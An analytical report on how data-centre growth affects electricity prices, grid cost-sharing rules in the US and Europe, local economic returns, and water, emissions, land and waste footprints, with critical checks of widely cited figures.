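The best evidence that growth in demand can hold prices down is a peer-reviewed article from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025). According to a summary of the laboratory's findings by the American Public Power Association, which represents municipal utilities, prices fell after inflation between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew fastest, and generally rose in states where demand shrank. The researchers' regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, confirmed the link.

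According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), the likely reason is that networks accounted for most of the increase in costs in those years, while extra generation was fairly cheap. States with growing demand could spread the network costs over more sales. The researchers found that a large data-centre load did not seem to change this conclusion. Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) reports that the 2026 update's key findings largely match the previous year's.

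But the link does not prove that growth caused the lower prices. Companies that use a lot of electricity prefer places where it is cheap and likely to stay cheap, which would produce the same pattern.

The Bank of Italy economists Ferriani and Gazzani found that average retail prices were higher in areas of the United States with more data-centre capacity. This is compatible with the Berkeley researchers' apparently opposite finding, which concerned changes in prices rather than their levels. Data centres may have been built where electricity was already expensive. Ferriani and Gazzani note that their comparison does not establish a cause either.

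The larger problem with the Berkeley result is that it describes the past. The Berkeley and Brattle researchers caution that the past may be a poor guide to the future, and give PJM as their example.

### What happened in PJM

PJM buys most of its capacity in auctions, usually well before the year when power stations must provide it. The price per megawatt-day was $28.92 for the year that began in June 2024. It was $269.92 for the following year, and in the three auctions since, it has been between $325 and $333, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026). Without temporary price caps, those three prices would have been higher. The first of the high prices began to reach customers in June 2025, after the period the Berkeley researchers studied.

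PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much of this is due to data centres by comparing the auction results with what they would have been without data centres. It attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges in the latest auction (38%) to data centres, the trade outlet Utility Dive reported. Over four auctions, it attributed $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion (46%) to them.

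Data centres accounted for $10.48 per MWh, or about 9%, of PJM's wholesale power price in the first seven months of 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about $105 more if its supplier passed on the full cost. This figure includes only capacity costs, so any effect on transmission charges or on the price of electricity itself would be extra.

The monitor's method probably overstates the long-run effect, because it removes the data centres from the calculation but keeps the same power stations. If demand had been lower, some owners would have earned less and might have closed their plants, which would have pushed prices back up.

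Customers are also paying for data centres that do not exist yet. PJM has to buy capacity in advance, so it relies on demand forecasts, including inflated ones from some utilities. In January 2026 the monitor found that forecasts of future data centres had raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed sites had raised them by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers’ Association's *Watchdog* (2026). The association, whose members buy a lot of electricity, put the cost of unbuilt data centres at $47 billion over three years in its headline. That appears to be wrong, because it is roughly the total cost of capacity in the three auctions up to then. The monitor attributed $23.1 billion of that total to data centres, built and unbuilt, according to Utility Dive (2026).

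High prices have so far attracted few new power stations, which would eventually bring prices down. In the latest auction, new plants and improvements to old ones came to only about 525 MW, according to PJM, less than a fifth of what OpenAI wants for its campus in Georgia. For the second auction in a row, PJM bought less reserve capacity than its target. New Jersey's investigation attributes this to uncertainty about future data-centre demand and PJM's own rules, since investors hesitate to build a plant that will run for decades if the demand may not appear.

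### Forecasts for the United States and Europe

Data centres will not necessarily push up prices everywhere, despite PJM's experience. Professor Darmouni of the French business school HEC Paris modelled 420 American data-centre projects planned by 2035, which would need about 100 GW of extra capacity. According to HEC Paris, the study found that they would raise nationwide electricity prices by about 2%. Other parts of the economy would lose output worth 0.07% of GDP, or roughly $20 billion a year at today's prices.

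Regions differ widely from the national average. HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026) reports that wholesale prices could rise by 20% to 40% in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas if companies built no new generation. Those states would suffer two-thirds of the losses. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage because wholesale prices make up only part of a bill.

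The evidence for Europe is mostly forecasts. In the analysis that Neiss reported in October 2026, Moody's expects data centres to use 30% of Ireland's electricity and 17% of the Netherlands' by 2035. The published summary supports UNECE's concern about cross-subsidies, but it does not measure them because it gives no estimate of how much prices would rise.

The consultancy AFRY, working for the Finnish government, estimated that average electricity prices would be about 10% higher in 2030 if data centres reached a demand of 2,500 MW, more than eight times their level in 2025. According to EnergyMarketPrice's *The swift growth of data centers in Finland* (2025), this would happen even if power production grew at a similar pace. For about 100 hours a year, or just over 1% of the time, data centres could push the hourly price above 50 cents per kilowatt-hour. They could avoid part of the increase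 by pausing some of their work in those hours.

The largest European estimate comes from the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, which wants a moratorium. On 2 December 2026 it warned that tripling the EU's data-centre capacity could cost €73.56 billion between 2027 and 2032, according to El Folio's *Los centros de datos podrían costar 73.560 millones a la UE* (2026). Of this, €28.8 billion is for networks and €44.76 billion is for gas.

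Over six years, that comes to about €12 billion a year. Spread evenly over the EU's electricity use of roughly 2,600 TWh, it would add about €4.70 per MWh, or €17 a year for a household using 3.5 MWh. Data centres would pay part of the total, since they buy the electricity that the gas plants generate, so the figure doesn't measure what other customers would lose.

The group also assumes very fast growth, with data centres in the EU using 358 TWh in 2032. ENTSO-E's high estimate for a larger set of countries is 254 TWh in 2035. If the EU misses its target for new capacity, as seems likely given the queues, the costs will be lower.

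### Minimum bills and long contracts

American utilities and regulators have done the most to make data centres pay for the networks they need. In 2025, regulators in Indiana, Ohio and Virginia approved special terms for large customers.

| Utility | Customers covered | Minimum payment | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana Michigan Power | New sites of 70 MW or more | 80% of contracted demand | 12 years, after up to 5 years of growing demand |
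| AEP Ohio | New data centres above 25 MW | 85% of contracted demand | Up to 12 years, including 4 years of growing demand |
| Dominion Energy Virginia, from 2027 | Customers of 25 MW or more | 85% for networks, 60% for generation | 14 years |

These terms bind the customers they cover. They also discourage speculative applications, because a company that signs for 300 MW has to pay for most of it even if it installs only half the chips it planned. After Ohio's rule took effect, AEP Ohio reported that requests in its queue had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

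Their main weakness is that the contracts are much shorter than the life of a power line. A minimum bill is also worth little if the customer is a subsidiary that has few assets and can go bankrupt, so utilities usually also ask for collateral or exit fees. Neiss reports that European grid operators increasingly demand financial guarantees too, mainly to stop projects from reserving capacity they will never use.

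AEP Ohio's tariff also does not protect other customers from the cost of scarce generation, because the company runs the network and customers' capacity costs depend on PJM's auction. Dominion owns power stations, so its minimum payment for generation protects other customers a little more.

### Texas law and the federal pledge

Texas lawmakers passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. The law covers new loads of 75 MW or more. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for the initial grid study, show that they control their site and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. Sites that connect after 2025 must also let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency.

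The bill lets the state's utility regulator decide how to divide transmission costs and instructs it to review the existing method. Under that method, a large customer's share depends on how much electricity it uses in four 15-minute periods a year, when demand peaks in each of the four summer months. A flexible data centre that predicts those periods and cuts its demand can avoid most of its transmission charge and still use the lines for the rest of the year. The method rewards the data centre for easing the peak, but the existing lines cost the same, so other customers pay a larger share.

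The federal government has so far relied on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the Trump administration brought technology executives together to sign in March 2026. According to Ferriani and Gazzani, the companies committed to securing new generation for their data centres and paying the full cost of infrastructure upgrades. If the companies do both, other customers would benefit more than they would from a minimum bill, because the pledge covers the shortage of power stations as well as the cost of wires. But Ferriani and Gazzani describe such commitments as non-binding, so a household whose bill rises cannot use the pledge to recover the extra cost.

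PJM's monitor wants a rule based on much the same idea. New data centres would either supply their own generation or have PJM buy it for them separately, through 15-year contracts, according to BTW Media. In the earlier example, the data centres would pay for the 500 MW of new power stations, however expensive, and other customers would still pay $100. The Trump administration urged PJM in January to hold an auction for contracts of this length. PJM is still working on rules for a special auction to cover its shortfalls.

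Data-centre companies can object that this singles them out, since new factories and heat pumps also use scarce capacity and their owners pay only the ordinary price. They are right in strict economic terms, but there is a practical case for treating them differently. No other group of customers in PJM's area is growing nearly as fast, and few can sign a 15-year contract for a power station as easily as Google or Microsoft.

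Taxpayers are also paying for some of the grid. Neiss reports that the US energy department announced 31 projects in September 2026 to add more than 23 GW of transmission capacity. Federal money covers $1.9 billion of the $5.25 billion total. The programme serves all customers, so only part of it benefits data centres.

### European rules on network charges

The European Union has no common rule yet on how data centres should share network costs. On 29 October 2026, EU energy ministers debated a proposed regulation on network charges, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Energy)* (2026). The regulation would apply directly in every member state, but only after the Council and the European Parliament both adopt it. Until then, national regulators decide how to divide the costs.

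Under binding rules, large new data centres in Ireland must already provide generation or storage and meet a renewable energy requirement. Spain also requires large new sites to use 80% renewable electricity, according to El Folio. These conditions limit the pressure on power prices but don't determine who pays for the network.

| Measure | Binding? | Covers network costs? | Covers scarce generation? |
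|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum bills in Indiana, Ohio and Virginia | Yes, for covered customers | Mostly | In part, depending on the utility |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Yes | Study fees now, transmission under review | Only through cuts in emergencies |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | No | Yes, on paper | Yes, on paper |
| Separate 15-year contracts in PJM | Proposal | No | Yes |
| Irish connection rules | Yes, for new sites | No | Yes |
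| EU regulation on network charges | Proposal | Would depend on the final text | Would depend on the final text |

### Jobs and taxes in Virginia and Ireland

UNECE warns that countries may use scarce electricity for AI, pay for the infrastructure and absorb the effects on their labour markets, while others capture the value. A region might reasonably accept slightly higher bills if data centres brought enough in return, but UNECE doubts that they always do.

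Data centres used about 26% of Virginia's electricity in 2024, according to Ferriani and Gazzani, which makes the state a good test case. JLARC estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs and adds $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy. That is only a little over 1% of Virginia's output.

Most of those jobs are in construction. JLARC found that a typical site employs about 1,500 people at the height of building work and about 50 once it is running. A state can keep its construction workers busy by continuing to build, but each year of building adds demand to the grid for decades. If building stops, most of the jobs end but the finished data centres keep using electricity.

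Counties benefit more from data centres than the state does. They can tax the computers inside a data centre as business property, and the taxable value stays high because companies replace chips every few years. JLARC found that data centres provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in counties and cities with established data-centre industries. That money can pay for schools or keep taxes on homes lower.

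The state, by contrast, gives up revenue. Virginia exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on their equipment, which saved the companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, or about $12,500 for each of the 74,000 jobs. JLARC found that the exemption brings in much less state revenue than it costs, though it also found that companies consider the exemption when deciding where to build. Without it, Virginia would probably lose some of the jobs and local taxes. But many other states offer similar exemptions, and much of their effect is to move projects between states.

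The people who gain from data centres are often not the people who pay for them. A homeowner in Loudoun County may get better-funded schools, while a household elsewhere in the state helps pay for the same data centres through its electricity bill and gets none of the local tax revenue. Even in Loudoun, where the financial benefits are probably greatest, the county board voted in September to pause new applications.

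The Irish evidence is older and comes from a less neutral source. In 2018 the accounting firm Grant Thornton studied the industry for IDA Ireland, the government agency that attracts foreign investors. It estimated that data centres had contributed €7.13 billion to the economy since 2010, or about €0.9 billion a year, and supported about 5,700 jobs, including construction. Irish data centres now use several times as much electricity as they did then, so these figures are little help in judging whether the newest sites justify the power they use.

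Ireland also collects large amounts of corporation tax from American technology companies. Some of them run data centres in the country, but the tax depends mainly on where a company records its profits, so another country could host many data centres and collect little. According to the consultancy magazine ThinkSet, Ireland also gives fiscal and financial support to data centres that adopt sustainability measures.

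Data centres provide few jobs per megawatt, but so do aluminium smelters, and that alone is not enough to condemn an industry. Jobs per megawatt matter where grid capacity is short and a data centre takes the place of something else. If the grid has spare power, the alternative to a data centre with 50 employees may be that nothing is built.

### Value captured abroad

The pattern of ownership supports UNECE's concern. Ferriani and Gazzani find that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together own around 70% of the world's self-built computing capacity, and Europe has only about 18% of all capacity. When one of these companies builds in Europe, it buys chips from elsewhere and sends most of the profit home. The host country keeps the wages, the local taxes and what the company pays for land, construction and electricity.

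The concern about labour markets is a weaker argument against hosting data centres. If AI replaces call-centre workers in Spain, it will do so whether the computers are in Madrid or Texas, so refusing a data centre would save electricity but would not protect those jobs.

Much of AI's value also goes to its users, wherever the computing takes place. The IEA estimates that AI could reduce energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points by improving their production processes. A German chemical company could get that benefit by using AI run in a Swedish data centre. A country can therefore gain from AI even if the profits from its data centres flow abroad, but it can also gain without hosting any, which weakens the case for building them at home.

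One of the two main answers from supporters of local data centres is investment. The European Data Centre Association expects €176 billion of it between 2026 and 2031, according to Enlit World's *Europe’s data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*. Local economies would benefit more from the money spent on construction, which employs local people, than from the money spent on imported computing equipment. In PwC's worldwide forecast, computing equipment takes most of the money.

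The other answer is digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run essential computing without depending on foreign governments or companies. Ferriani and Gazzani consider this possibly the most important issue for Europe, because it relies heavily on foreign-controlled infrastructure for cloud services and for training the most advanced AI models. If AI becomes as important to hospitals, banks and armed forces as they expect, a dispute with the country that controls the computers could be very damaging. A government might then sensibly accept higher electricity prices as insurance, as some governments pay to store gas or grain.

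Locating data centres in Europe provides only part of that protection. A data centre in Frankfurt is subject to German and EU law, and it would keep working if an undersea cable failed. But if an American company owns it, American courts can order the company to hand over data it holds there, and executives at the company's headquarters can decide which customers get its newest chips. European ownership would remove some of this dependence, though the chips would still come mostly from American designers and Asian factories.

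CERRE notes that differences in electricity prices, grid constraints and planning rules are already shifting some projects towards the Nordic countries and the edges of Europe. For the EU as a whole, this can be a sensible use of cheap power. Nordic households whose electricity prices rise may disagree, because they pay more for sovereignty that all of Europe shares.

A government that wants more from a data centre than wages and property tax has to ask for it before the centre connects to the grid. It could give priority to projects that reserve part of their computing for domestic companies, universities or public services at an agreed price. Such terms would make the most sense when a company asks for public money, a tax exemption or an earlier place in the connection queue, because it would get something valuable in return.

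## Water, emissions, land and waste

A government that sets terms before a data centre connects to the grid can ask about its environmental effects as well as its economic benefits. According to UNECE, environmental rules are widening beyond electricity use but remain fragmented, and regulators lack the data to enforce them well. The rules described so far show this fragmentation, as Ireland's connection policy deals with renewable electricity while the temporary Dutch limits mainly protected land.

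UNECE wants reporting to cover a site's whole life cycle, and assessments to include the combined effect of neighbouring sites. Suppose an aquifer can supply another 3 billion litres a year before users take out more than rain puts back, and five data centres each apply to take 1 billion litres a year. Each would pass a separate assessment, but together they would exceed the limit by 2 billion litres a year.

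### Emissions by grid and by certificate

Most of a data centre's emissions come from the power stations that supply it. A company can calculate these emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies the site's electricity use by the local grid's average emissions per unit of electricity. The market-based method also accounts for the company's purchases, such as certificates showing that a wind or solar farm generated a given amount of electricity.

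The location-based and market-based methods can give very different results. A data centre that draws an average of 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year. On the American grid, that causes about 300,000 tonnes of emissions by the location-based method. If the owner buys certificates for 876 GWh of solar power, the market-based figure is zero, even though the site still uses electricity from other power stations at night.

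Certificates can still do some good. A long-term contract with a planned wind farm may help its developer finance it, but a certificate from an old hydropower plant probably changes nothing. Readers need both figures and some information about the contracts to judge a company's claim to run on clean power.

Grid averages have a weakness too, because they don't show how power plant owners respond to a new data centre. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) write in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University (UNU) report, that the owners of the coal-fired Clover Power Station in Virginia have put off its closure until 2045 as demand from data centres grows. The extra emissions from keeping such a plant open can be much higher than the grid average.

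The IEA expects data-centre emissions to rise by 70% by 2030. Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* (2026) reports that gas may supply 60% of the electricity for American data centres by then. In China, coal will supply about half and renewables most of the rest, according to InternetUA's *Викиди вуглецю від дата-центрів для ШІ зростуть на 70% до 2030 року* (2026). In the EU, renewables will supply 70%, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported.

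A modern gas-fired station emits around 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and a coal-fired one more than 900. If everything else on the American and Chinese grids were carbon-free, a data centre would cause about 240 grams per kilowatt-hour in the United States in 2030 and at least 450 in China. Both figures would be higher if they included methane leaks from gas wells and coal mines.

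The IEA expects electricity use to double over the same period, so a 70% rise in emissions implies that emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by about 15%. Aczel and colleagues assume that emissions per kilowatt-hour stay at the same world average, about 422 grams, in 2025 and 2030. They multiply this by electricity use in each year and get 189 million tonnes for 2025 and 399 million for 2030. Applying the IEA's 70% rise to their 2025 figure gives about 320 million tonnes for 2030.

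That is less than 1% of the roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide the world emits from energy use each year. But data centres are one of the few parts of the electricity system whose emissions are growing quickly. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that emissions from all electricity generation will rise by 1% in 2026 and then level off in 2027.

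### What the 9.3 trillion litres covers

The most widely repeated water figure also comes from the UNU report. It says data centres' electricity use in 2030 will have a water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres, enough to meet the basic domestic needs of everyone in Sub-Saharan Africa. That is about 9.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, based on the 945 TWh of electricity use that the researchers assume.

Aczel and colleagues count only the water used to produce electricity, and state that they did not quantify the water data centres use for cooling on site. Readers can easily miss this because the report's photographs and local examples are mostly about data centres' own water use.

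The UNU total leaves out water used for cooling on site, which would add at most about 15% by a rough calculation. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, and many sites remove that heat by evaporating water. Each litre that evaporates carries away about 0.68 kilowatt-hours, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes about 1.5 litres. If every data centre in the world removed all its heat this way, they would evaporate about 1.4 trillion litres in 2030. The true figure will be lower, because many sites use outside air or closed systems that evaporate little water.

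Data centres often take in more water than they evaporate, because salts build up in the remaining water and they have to drain some of it regularly. Withdrawal is the amount taken in, and consumption is the amount that does not return. A town's water company has to supply the full withdrawal, even if much of it comes back as wastewater.

The world average of 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour is so high mainly because of hydropower and bioenergy. Water evaporates from the surface of reservoirs, and energy crops take up a great deal of it. The UNU researchers put bioenergy's water footprint at more than 30 times that of coal. Cooling at power stations uses much less water than the average. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity has to get rid of two kilowatt-hours of heat for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, which would evaporate about 3 litres. A modern gas plant wastes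 less heat and needs less than 1 litre.

This makes the 9.3 trillion litres a poor estimate of the extra water use that new data centres will cause. A reservoir in Brazil loses about the same amount of water whether or not anyone builds a data centre nearby. If a new site in Texas gets its electricity from a gas plant, the extra water used per unit of electricity is a small fraction of the world average.

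The researchers' own data imply a lower total. Almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States, where generating a kilowatt-hour takes 43% to 66% less water than the world average. If American sites used 45% of the electricity, and generating the rest took the world average amount of water per kilowatt-hour, the total would be about 6.6 to 7.5 trillion litres. Including water evaporated on site could bring the total back up to nearly 9 trillion litres at most.

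The comparison with Sub-Saharan Africa also depends on a very low standard of 20 litres per person per day. It illustrates a quantity and does not mean that data centres will take this water from Africans. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), the UN's announcement of the report, makes this distinction less clear with a headline about AI threatening natural resources "for billions".

The Australian Science Media Centre's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns* attributes all 945 TWh to AI, although the UNU researchers expect AI to account for 40% of it. On their figures, AI's share of the water would be about 3.7 trillion litres. The same page quotes an expert who says it is not scientifically accurate to put the whole burden on AI.

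### Why low carbon can mean more water

The UNU report is more useful for comparing countries. It shows that a site with low emissions can have a large water footprint. The table applies the report's national averages to a data centre that draws 100 MW all year, and excludes on-site cooling.

| Grid | Emissions a year | Water for electricity a year |
|---|---|---|
| World average | 370,000 tonnes | 8.6 billion litres |
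| United States | 300,000 tonnes | 2.9–4.9 billion litres |
| Sweden | 33,000–44,000 tonnes | 18 billion litres |
| Brazil | 85,000 tonnes | 25 billion litres |

Moving the site from the United States to Sweden would cut its emissions by almost nine-tenths but make its water footprint about four to six times as large. Aczel and colleagues conclude that governments should consider carbon, water and land together, since improving one can make another worse.

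Adding up litres of water used in different places can mislead. Swedish towns are rarely short of the water that evaporates from the country's reservoirs. A company that chose a dry part of Arizona over Sweden to reduce its total water use would probably do more harm. A useful report would include where and when the water was used and how scarce it was there.

### Small totals and dry places

The case against alarm about water is that data centres use little compared with other industries. On the assumptions above, generating electricity for American data centres would use 1.4 to 2.4 trillion litres in 2030. The United States withdraws more than 400 trillion litres a year in total, so the share is well under 1%. Much of this water returns to rivers, so data centres' share of the water consumed would be higher, but still small. Farms use far more, and better irrigation could save more water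 than any change to data centres.

People in dry regions can accept all of this and still object, because their water comes from one river or aquifer, whatever the national average is. Google's data centre in Mesa, Arizona, has a permit to use 5.5 billion litres a year, according to Aczel and colleagues. At 400 litres per person per day, a plausible rate for a hot American suburb, that would supply about 38,000 people. The permit is an upper limit and the site may use much less, but the local water authority has to plan for the possibility that it will use the full amount.

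Data centres that use evaporative cooling put the most strain on local water supplies in hot weather, when they need the most water, farms and gardens also need it, and rivers are low. A site that averages a million litres a day over the year might take three million on the hottest days and almost none in winter, so its annual total would understate this strain.

A Microsoft complex in Middenmeer, in the north of the Netherlands, used about 84 million litres of water in 2021, which the UNU researchers describe as a year of severe drought. That is roughly what 1,800 Dutch people use at home, a small amount for a large industrial site, but it was at least four times the earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million litres. Farmers who had to save water have opposed the complex since they learned this. The case is better evidence for UNECE's complaint about poor data than for fears of a national water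 shortage.

In Uruguay, a drought in 2023 left Montevideo's tap water too salty to drink, and plans for a Google data centre added to public anger over industry's water use. In the Mexican state of Querétaro, a hub of the country's data-centre industry, a long drought has shrunk the El Centenario reservoir while companies continue to build data centres. The UNU report does not show how much of the shortage in either place data centres caused. The planned Google site cannot have caused any of Montevideo's shortage because it had not yet opened. Residents objected to adding a large new user to a water supply that had already failed.

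Companies can avoid most of the local water use by cooling without evaporation, but this usually takes more electricity. A site whose computers draw 77 MW, with evaporative cooling and a PUE of 1.2, would evaporate up to 1.2 billion litres of water a year. If dry cooling raised the PUE to 1.3, the site would need another 67 GWh of electricity a year. At American averages, generating this would use 0.2 to 0.4 billion litres of water, mostly elsewhere, and add about 23,000 tonnes of emissions. Dry cooling is probably worthwhile in a desert city, but probably not beside a large river in a wet country, at least in most years. In August 2022 the Rhine fell low enough to disrupt the industries along it, and companies are planning data centres there that would use river water for cooling.

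The extra electricity used for dry cooling also adds to demand on the hottest afternoons, when many grids are already close to their limits. A water authority that insists on dry cooling can therefore make it harder for the grid operator to meet peak demand. This is a practical reason for the two bodies to assess a site together, as UNECE recommends.

### Land, minerals and discarded equipment

The UNU researchers estimate that supplying data centres with electricity will require more than 14,500 square kilometres of land in 2030, an area larger than Northern Ireland. The estimate covers power stations, reservoirs and the land used to extract fuel. It excludes the data centres themselves, although the Australian Science Media Centre describes it as the land that AI data centres need.

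The buildings take up far less land. At ten hectares for every 70 MW, the ratio in the Dutch limits, data centres with 160 GW of grid connections would cover about 230 square kilometres, less than 2% of the UNU figure. Even five times that area would be small compared with the land used to generate their electricity.

The total area of land used does not show how much harm that use does. Farmers can usually grow crops between wind turbines, while a reservoir or an opencast coal mine leaves no room for anything else. The UNU estimates that replacing coal with bioenergy, the most extreme case, cuts emissions by 72% on average but takes about 100 times as much land. The researchers put the land footprint of British electricity at more than four times the world average, although its emissions are fairly low. This does not mean that a data centre in Britain destroys more countryside than one that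 runs on coal.

For a town near a data centre, the location usually matters more than the total area of land used. Building on ten hectares of good farmland or wetland can be a serious loss, while reusing an old factory site of the same size may be no loss. National figures for land per kilowatt-hour don't show this difference.

Materials are harder to measure than land because the supply chain is long. Servers, batteries and cables contain copper, lithium, cobalt and rare earths, and some chips contain gallium, which is mainly a by-product of refining aluminium ore. Mining uses energy and water and can pollute soil and rivers. The UNU report describes these effects but doesn't quantify them, so even this unusually broad study falls well short of the life-cycle accounts that UNECE wants.

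According to the report, AI infrastructure could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. For comparison, the world threw away about 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022.

A rough check suggests that 2.5 million tonnes is too high for the computers alone. The IEA's forecasts imply that AI-focused data centres will use about 525 TWh in 2030, an average of 60 GW. With 1.5-kilowatt chips, 70% utilisation and a PUE of 1.3, that would be about 44 million chips. If each chip and its share of the server and rack weighed 20 kilograms, the total would be about 0.9 million tonnes. Replacing a fifth of this equipment each year would produce about 0.18 million tonnes of waste. Batteries, cooling equipment and transformers would add to this, but they last longer than chips, and owners would have to discard a great deal of them to reach 2.5 million tonnes.

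The content of the waste matters as well as its weight, because old electronics can contain lead, cadmium and mercury. Aczel and colleagues warn that these metals can contaminate soil and water where recycling is poor. The harm depends largely on whether companies resell old servers, recover the metals or send the equipment to places where people take it apart in the open air.

Replacing chips early can reduce emissions from electricity, because a new chip may do the same work with half the power, but it also means more mining, manufacturing and waste. While computing is in short supply, data centre owners will probably use the added efficiency to do more work, so waste would increase without any saving in electricity. A report that covers only the site's operation would show the better efficiency but omit the effects of producing and discarding the chips.

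### What companies have to disclose

The European Union has one of the broadest reporting schemes. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have to report annual data, including energy use, floor area, water intake, renewable electricity and reused waste heat. The scheme covers several of the footprints on UNECE's list, but not the emissions from making the equipment, the waste from discarding it or the water used at power stations.

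The scheme's larger weakness is that little of the information reaches the public. The EU publishes totals and averages instead of each site's figures, so a farmer in Middenmeer could not use the published data to check on a nearby data centre. Many owners have also not sent in their reports.

The EU intended the reports as a first step towards a common rating of data centres, and the Commission has planned a label based on that rating. A label could help customers choose between sites, especially if it showed water and energy separately. But efficiency ratios do not measure a site's size. A 1 GW campus with a PUE of 1.1 would score better than a 10 MW site with a PUE of 1.4, while using about a hundred times as much electricity. A label alone would therefore not address UNECE's concern about the combined effect of large sites in one area.

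Companies' disclosures about individual AI models are even patchier. Meta reported using 21 GWh to train a version of its Llama 3 model in 2024, and information released with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B implies about 2.5 GWh, according to Aczel and colleagues. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but outside analysts estimate 50 to 70 GWh. Even the highest of these figures is less than 0.02% of the electricity data centres used in 2025. Such figures help researchers compare models, but people who live near a data centre need to know how much water and power that site uses.

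On 23 June 2026 the UN launched a transparency initiative and asked the major AI companies to disclose the full environmental impact of their data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs* (2026). It also asked them to commit to running all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030. *UN urges AI firms to come clean on their environmental costs* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the appeal by António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, to the UNU report published earlier that month.

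Guterres has no power to make companies comply, and the renewable target is far above what the IEA expects. If gas supplies 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030 and coal supplies half of it for Chinese ones, companies in both countries could meet the target only on paper, by buying certificates. Even the EU would reach only 70%. The target also excludes nuclear power, which helps make the French and Swedish grids among the world's cleanest.

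The request for disclosure is more realistic, because companies already meter their electricity and water. They could publish monthly figures for both at each site, along with their emissions calculated by the location-based and market-based methods. Some will object that competitors could use the figures to work out how much computing a company has. A regulator could partly address this by delaying publication for a few months, and the figures would still be recent enough for a town deciding whether its aquifer can supply another data centre.
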